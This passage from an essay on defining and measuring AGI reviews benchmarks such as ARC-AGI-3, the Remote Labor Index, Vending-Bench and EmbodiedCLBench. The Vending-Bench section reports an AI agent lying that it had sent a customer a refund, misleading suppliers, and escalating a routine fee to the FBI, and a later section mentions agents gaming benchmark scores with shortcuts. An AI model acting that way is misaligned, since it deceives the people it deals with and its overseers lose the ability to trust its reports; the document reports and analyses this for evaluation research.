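Goldfeder and colleagues want to drop the word "general" because they don't think human intelligence is general. Evolution fitted people for a limited range of tasks, and people overlook the tasks outside that range. Magnus Carlsen seems brilliant at chess only compared with other people, since ordinary computers can easily beat him. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, objected to an earlier version of this argument. He said that a human brain could in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real people have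 too little of each to handle more than a tiny fraction of possible problems.

This is true, but "general" doesn't have to mean "universal". We call doctors general practitioners even though they don't perform heart surgery. Goldfeder and colleagues reject several definitions of AGI as inconsistent because the definitions cover only human or economically valuable tasks, but they are inconsistent only if "general" means "universal".

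Their own target also has some of the faults they find in others. They reject OpenAI's definition because testing it would require an ever-growing set of tasks, but "any task humans can do" is at least as broad. They admit they have not defined which other tasks are useful, and leave that to later work. Ranking systems by learning speed still requires deciding how much each task counts, because one system may learn languages faster while another learns bookkeeping faster.

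Goldfeder and colleagues' new target makes learning central, as Chollet's definition does, but it doesn't require a system to learn during use or to have goals. They recommend world models as a promising way to build adaptable systems, but their definition doesn't require them. Anyone measuring progress towards the target would still have to decide whether to include three-month jobs, whether the system may forget each skill afterwards, and how much help a person may give it.

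## Tests that require exploring, acting and learning

ARC-AGI-3 uses tasks that take a person about 20 minutes at most. The system must complete each one without help but doesn't have to remember anything afterwards. Other recent tests involve much longer jobs or let a system practise first, but none of them is a good measure of all three conditions: understanding consequences, continual learning and agency.

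### How ARC-AGI-3 works

The ARC Prize Foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes 135 small games that its own studio made for the benchmark. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid of squares in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, they can use up to five keys, undo a move or click on a square. Nothing moves until they act, so quick reflexes don't help. The games contain no letters, numbers or familiar pictures, and no conventions such as green meaning "go". They assume some very basic knowledge, such as that objects persist and things bounce.

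Nobody tells the player the rules or the aim. Suppose that in one game the keys move a blue square, and that touching a yellow block turns a pattern in the corner. The player has to:

1. press keys to find out what they do
2. work out a rule that predicts the results, such as "each touch turns the pattern by a quarter"
3. guess what would win the level, perhaps making the pattern match another one on the screen
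4. plan a route that touches the block the right number of times, and change the plan if something unexpected happens.

The first level of each game is easy and introduces the basic idea, and later levels combine what the player has learned so far. Luck hardly helps after the first level, since the designers wanted a program that presses keys at random to win at most once in 10,000 attempts.

The score depends on how few actions the system needs. If a typical successful person finishes a level in h actions and the system takes a actions, it scores (h/a)² for that level. A system that takes 20 actions where a person takes 10 gets 25%, and one that takes 100 gets 1%. Later levels count for more, because each level's weight is its number. Suppose a system plays a game with five levels. It matches the human figure on the first three, takes twice as many actions on the fourth and never finishes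 the fifth:

(1 × 1 + 2 × 1 + 3 × 1 + 4 × 0.25 + 5 × 0) / 15 = 7/15 ≈ 47%

A system can earn a little extra for beating the human figure, but a cap prevents one shortcut from distorting the result. The final score is the average over all the games. Only moves in the game count as actions, so a system loses no points for reasoning longer.

ARC Prize says that humans can solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least two of the ten members of the public who tried each game finished it. The designers kept only games that met this standard, and the human figure for each level leaves out anyone who never completed that level. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI estimated from the official records that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games. A score near 100% is therefore well above what an ordinary person achieves.

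### Scores from March to November 2026

When the benchmark came out in March, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest of four leading models, with 0.5%. Newer models did no better in ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, where OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 0.43%. In July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8% and Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2%, according to ARC Prize's *Results*. GPT-6 Astra followed in September.

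ARC Prize now runs models in two harnesses. The standard harness is the same for every company's model and keeps only the model's own notes. The provider adapter uses the developer's own features for preserving hidden reasoning and condensing a long history. The table combines ARC Prize's results with the standard-harness scores that *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports for the newer models.

| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
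|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (October) | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November) | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November) | 70.3% | 100% |

In an adapter run that scored 98.6%, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize found that once a leading model has worked out how a game works, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person. ARC Prize had expected AI systems to need much more exploration than people, even when they solved a game.

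Astra used actions efficiently but cost far more than the human testers. Its 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 each, while the testers received about $13 per game attempted, plus $5 for each one completed. Whether the cost matters depends on what we want to measure. Chollet's definition of intelligence concerns how much experience a system needs, and Astra did better than people on that measure.

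### What the gap between harnesses shows

The Next Web's headline *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* is misleading, because both of Astra's scores came from a harness. The harnesses differ in what they let the model remember.

OpenAI had looked into this in July, after GPT-5.6 Sol did surprisingly badly. The official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every move, leaving it only its earlier moves and some brief notes. Once that record passed 175,000 characters, the harness began deleting the oldest moves too. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it, the same model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote a sixth as much text.

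According to The Decoder, Chollet thinks it is fair to give a model this help. He rules out harnesses built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format, but accepts general settings that any customer can use. ARC Prize's paper reports that one specially built harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one public game, while on another game the model scored 0% with or without it. The improvement on the first game probably came from what the harness's builders knew about that game. The provider adapter contains no such knowledge, so Astra had to work out the games itself.

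The adapter is also closer to the conditions for the human testers, who remembered what they had been thinking a moment earlier. But the standard harness tests something useful too, because the model must decide what will matter later and write it down. Any system that can take in only a limited amount of text will have to do this in a job that lasts months. ARC Prize believes a future AGI should also be able to solve the games in the standard harness. Astra's 62.7% there suggests the model is much worse at keeping notes than at playing.

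The hidden reasoning may not explain the whole gap. With Astra's reasoning effort set to "none", the score still rose from 35.2% in the standard harness to 96.7% with the adapter. That setting should leave little reasoning to preserve, so much of the improvement probably came from a better record of the game itself.

The difference between GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% and Astra's 99.9% reflects changes in both the model and the harness. The increase from 7.8% to 62.7% is a fairer measure of how much the model improved, and it is still very large.

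A model can also do well with little more than a good set of notes. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry in this year's ARC Prize competition that ran an openly available model on a single graphics card, without internet access. The system tested guesses about a game's rules in short bursts of actions, then saved the confirmed rules, the rejected guesses and any reusable programs in files. It scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard, although nobody had trained its weights on the test games. Frieder designed the system for this competition, so some of the credit for its method belongs to a person, but the system made the discoveries about each game itself.

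### What ARC-AGI-3 measures

Understanding consequences is the condition ARC-AGI-3 measures best. A player who can't predict what an action will do wastes moves, and wasted moves lower the score. Astra's behaviour gives some direct evidence of a world model. In a separate trial where it could write and run code, it built a maze solver for one game, added rules for combat and moving patrols, and wrote a program to check its predictions against what happened in the game.

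A model can do well on ordinary puzzles and still do badly on these tests. In ARC-AGI-2, the previous benchmark in the series, a model sees a few examples of a pattern changing and must give the next result, with no chance to experiment. Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 81.7% on it in November but only 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3. The choice of harness may explain part of the difference, but a gap this wide suggests that finding things out by acting is a separate ability.

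The benchmark tests only part of agency. The paper calls one of its four components "goal-setting", but each game's designers chose its goal, and the player has to discover it. A system can do this perfectly without deciding for itself what to pursue. It does have to pursue the goal over many moves, and the best arguments that general intelligence requires agency are about this kind of agency.

The test requires little continual learning. The player has to remember what it learned on earlier levels, but only until the game ends, so a system that forgot each game right after finishing it could still score 100%.

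A system can also score well without exploring. ARC Prize showed this by publishing a program that gets 100% on the public games by replaying human players' moves, much as Block's machine replays recorded conversations. Replaying moves doesn't work on the private games, but a developer could still train a model on so many similar games that few of the private ones would be unfamiliar. ARC Prize believes that something like this happened with the earlier benchmarks, intentionally or not. When ARC Prize tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model's reasoning used the correct numbers for the colours, although nobody had told it which number stood for which colour.

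This helps explain why ARC Prize does not call Astra AGI, although it considers the result a major milestone. Its main reason is that the games are small and closed. Each has fixed rules and a definite way to win, and the same action in the same situation always has the same effect. Real work rarely meets these conditions. Toby Walsh told Information Age that the benchmark measures only "fluid intelligence and adaptive efficiency", and that there will probably never be a single test for AGI because it is general.

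ARC Prize had warned before Astra's result that a near-perfect score would not prove AGI, so it does not seem to have changed its standard in response. It defines AGI as learning any human skill as efficiently as a person can, and a few dozen games are a small sample of those skills. ARC Prize is now working on ARC-AGI-4, which Faisal reports will test whether systems can invent new ideas and should come out in early 2027.

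### The Remote Labor Index

Real jobs are messier than games. Mazeika and colleagues at the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI introduced the Remote Labor Index in October 2025 to measure how much paid freelance work AI agents could do. They collected 240 projects that freelancers had already completed, including animations, floor plans, simple video games and data dashboards. The projects took the freelancers about 29 hours on average, though half took less than 12.

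The agent receives the client's brief and files and must produce the finished work. Human evaluators compare the result with the freelancer's version and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. The score is the share of projects that pass. Manus, the best agent in the original study, scored 2.5%. Poor quality was the most common reason for rejection, but agents also delivered damaged files, left out parts of the job or produced videos that were far too short.

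The study came out almost a year before the models in the table of ARC-AGI-3 scores, so we can't use its figures to judge today's agents.

The index measures the ability to pursue a goal somebody else has set, since most projects take many steps and the agent has to notice when part of the work is missing. It also tests some understanding of consequences. For example, an agent that edits a 3D model has to foresee how the change will look from other angles, or check afterwards.

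But an agent can succeed without learning anything that lasts, because nothing it discovers in one project helps with the next. It could also do well at projects that closely resemble its training data by following familiar routines. Mazeika and colleagues left out work that requires talking to the client or working in a team, so the agent never has to ask what an unclear brief means or respond to a complaint. A freelancer who works for the same client for a year learns a lot that the index can't measure.

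### Running a simulated business

Vending-Bench, which Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs published in February 2025, tests whether an agent can keep one job going for a long time. The agent runs a simulated vending machine, starting with $500 and paying a $2 daily fee. It has to find suppliers, order stock by email, fill the machine, set prices and collect the cash. Each step is easy, but the agent goes through thousands of them, far more than it can keep in its input at once, so it has tools for storing notes. The score is the value of its money and stock at the end.

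Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model in the first study, finished with an average of $2,218 over five runs, while a person who played once finished with $844. But Sonnet's worst run ended with $476, less than it started with. In one run, it assumed that an order had arrived because the delivery date had come, which a person would probably have checked, and it couldn't stock the machine. It decided to close the business, and when the simulation kept charging the daily fee, it tried to report this to the FBI as a crime. Backlund and Petersson found that such breakdowns didn't coincide with the model's input filling up, so running out of memory was not the obvious cause.

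Andon Labs released a harder version, Vending-Bench 2, in November 2025. It lasts a simulated year and includes suppliers who overcharge or go out of business. Google's Gemini 3 Pro ended with about $5,500, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached about $8,000 in February 2026. Andon Labs estimates that a good strategy could earn about $63,000. This gives some idea of how much room the test leaves for improvement, though both models are older than GPT-6 Astra.

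Vending-Bench is a better test of pursuing a goal over time than ARC-AGI-3, because a mistake in March can still cost money in June. It also rewards an agent for discovering and remembering which products sell. But anyone who knew how the simulation calculates demand could write a short program with fixed rules for prices and orders, and it would probably make a good profit without learning anything. The benchmark also covers only one kind of business, and each run starts from nothing, so an agent can't benefit from earlier runs.

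The bank balance also doesn't show how the agent earned the money. Andon Labs reported that Opus 4.6 told a customer it had sent a refund when it hadn't, and misled suppliers to get lower prices. In a real shop, that customer and those suppliers might stop doing business with the agent, and a simulation that leaves out such consequences is a poor test of whether the agent understands them.

### Tests of continual learning

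To test continual learning, researchers need to compare how a system performs with and without some experience. *EmbodiedCLBench* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) does this with household chores in a simulated home. It has 168 basic tasks, such as putting a cup on a table, and 100 advanced tasks, such as tidying a room, which combine elements from several basic ones.

At each step the agent sees a picture of the room and picks from a list of actions. Some lead directly to the goal, some are detours and some are impossible, such as picking up an object that is out of reach. The shortest solution to an advanced task has 12 steps, and the agent is allowed three more.

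Without practice, agents completed between 3% and 12% of the advanced tasks, depending on the model and the harness. They then did two related basic tasks before each advanced one. Some kept the full record of this practice in their input, and others kept only a short summary of skills, which they wrote themselves. Either method raised success rates to between 16% and 52%. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra had the best result. In the Codex harness, it improved from 11% to 52% with the full record but only to 26% with its own summary. In the Hermes harness, it did better with the summary (34%) than with the record (16%), so neither method was better overall.

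These big improvements may not require the agent to learn much. If we ignore the three spare steps, an agent that picks the right action 83% of the time will complete a 12-step task in about 11% of attempts (0.83¹²). If it picks the right action 94% of the time, it will succeed in about 48%. An agent could improve that much just by learning how the test works, for example that it has to walk to an object and look at it before picking it up.

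Huang and colleagues found that agents chose fewer impossible actions after practice, which fits this explanation. So does their finding that a single practice task gave most of the benefit, while further tasks brought no consistent improvement. A bookkeeper would show the same pattern if they learned where things are in the office on the first morning but did not learn to do the job better after that.

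The benchmark also leaves out much of what continual learning involves. The agents go straight from practice to the test, so the benchmark doesn't measure what they would remember after a month or whether new skills would interfere with old ones. Their weights don't change either. And despite the benchmark's name, the agents choose from written options and see stored pictures of the results, rather than controlling a body.

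According to Huang and colleagues, other tests of continual learning use coding, question answering, websites and simulated worlds in which past behaviour affects what happens later. StreamBench, a simple example published by Cheng-Kuang Wu and colleagues in 2024, gives a model a long series of questions, with feedback after each answer on whether it was right. Models improved more when they stored only their correct answers as examples. StreamBench tests steady improvement more directly than a single practice session does, but real work seldom provides feedback after every step.

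### What the tests cover

Any test can reward behaviour its designers didn't intend. Lassiter and Bent cite research showing that agents often use shortcuts to raise their benchmark scores, and that evaluations seldom detect or penalise this. The table lists the main condition each test measures and how a system could score well without meeting it.

| Test | Main condition | How to score well without meeting it | What it leaves out |
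|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3 | Understanding consequences | Train on very similar games | Lasting memory, chance, open-ended goals |
| Remote Labor Index | Agency: pursuing a given goal | Follow routines from similar projects in training | Talking to clients, learning from one project to the next |
| Vending-Bench | Agency over a long period | Use fixed rules that happen to suit the simulation | Other kinds of work, learning between runs |
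| EmbodiedCLBench | Continual learning | Learn the test's format from one example | Retention, interference, control of a body |

Continual learning is the least well tested of the three. A firm would learn little from any of these scores about whether an AI bookkeeper would be better in its third month than in its first. To find out, it would have to run something like the trial with forty invented suppliers, which takes much longer than a benchmark that developers can finish in a day.

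### Proposed tests and the Marcus–Brundage tasks

On 10 September 2026, a week after Astra's launch, the AGI Society compared what was publicly known about the model with tests that researchers had proposed for general intelligence. It found that nobody had directly evaluated Astra on some of the proposed dimensions. Even for Turing's imitation game, the Society could cite only evidence from earlier GPT models.

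Astra's results were also uneven. OpenAI reported 97.6% on the hardest level of FrontierMath, which consists of research-level mathematics problems, but 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use, and 41.4% on AutomationBench. We can't compare the percentages directly because the tests measure different things, but Astra came closer to the maximum score in mathematics than in office work.

Besides the coffee test, three older proposals would tell us more about the three conditions than the benchmarks do:

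- The robot student test asks a machine to enrol at a university, attend classes like anyone else and earn a degree.
- Nils Nilsson's employment test asks what share of ordinary human jobs it can do.
- In the Piaget–MacGyver Room, it has to pass any test that someone can build from the objects in a room.

None of the AGI Society's headline results for Astra comes from such tests. The tests are slow and expensive, and some need a robot, which makes it hard to tell whether a failure is due to poor intelligence or poor hardware. The student test would be especially informative about continual learning, because students have to build on what they learned in last year's courses. The Remote Labor Index resembles Nilsson's test but covers only work that a freelancer can do alone and send as a file.

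The comparison also shows why the achievements of different systems should be assessed separately. An internal OpenAI model more capable than Astra produced the company's proof for the Navier–Stokes problem. Astra then put the proof into a form that software could check. If one system finds proofs, another runs a shop and a third controls a robot, it doesn't follow that any of them is general.

The ten tasks that Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage drew up in December 2024 at least apply to a single list of abilities. Their bet is about whether AI will be able to do eight of them by the end of 2027:

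- follow a new film, including its jokes and plot twists, and summarise it without spoilers or inventions
- answer questions about a new novel that go beyond what the text states outright
- write engaging short biographies and obituaries without made-up facts
- learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours, and solve original puzzles in it
- write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases
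- write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language or by working with someone who isn't an expert
- write books good enough for a Pulitzer Prize
- write screenplays good enough for an Oscar
- make paradigm-shifting scientific discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize
- turn proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that software can check.

AI systems have made obvious progress on some of these tasks. Astra's work on the Navier–Stokes proof is good evidence of progress on the last one, but it is a single proof and the task covers proofs of every kind. ARC-AGI-3 is close to the video game task, but its silent puzzles are much simpler than most commercial games. OpenAI also cites GPT-5.6 Sol beating a randomised challenge in Slay the Spire 2, which was released after the model's training cutoff. That is impressive, but the model may well have read a lot about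 the first Slay the Spire.

The tests that require prize-worthy books and screenplays are harder to settle, because the results depend on readers' taste. The two sides could read the same novel and disagree about whether it deserved a Pulitzer.

The list is also an odd standard for Marcus to rely on. He, Quattrociocchi and their co-authors criticised Chen and colleagues for judging general intelligence by behaviour, and complained that current models lack persistent goals. But these ten tasks measure a system almost entirely by its results. Only the video game clearly requires learning by acting, and none of the tasks requires the system to remember anything afterwards, so a model with fixed weights and no memory between tasks could do all ten.
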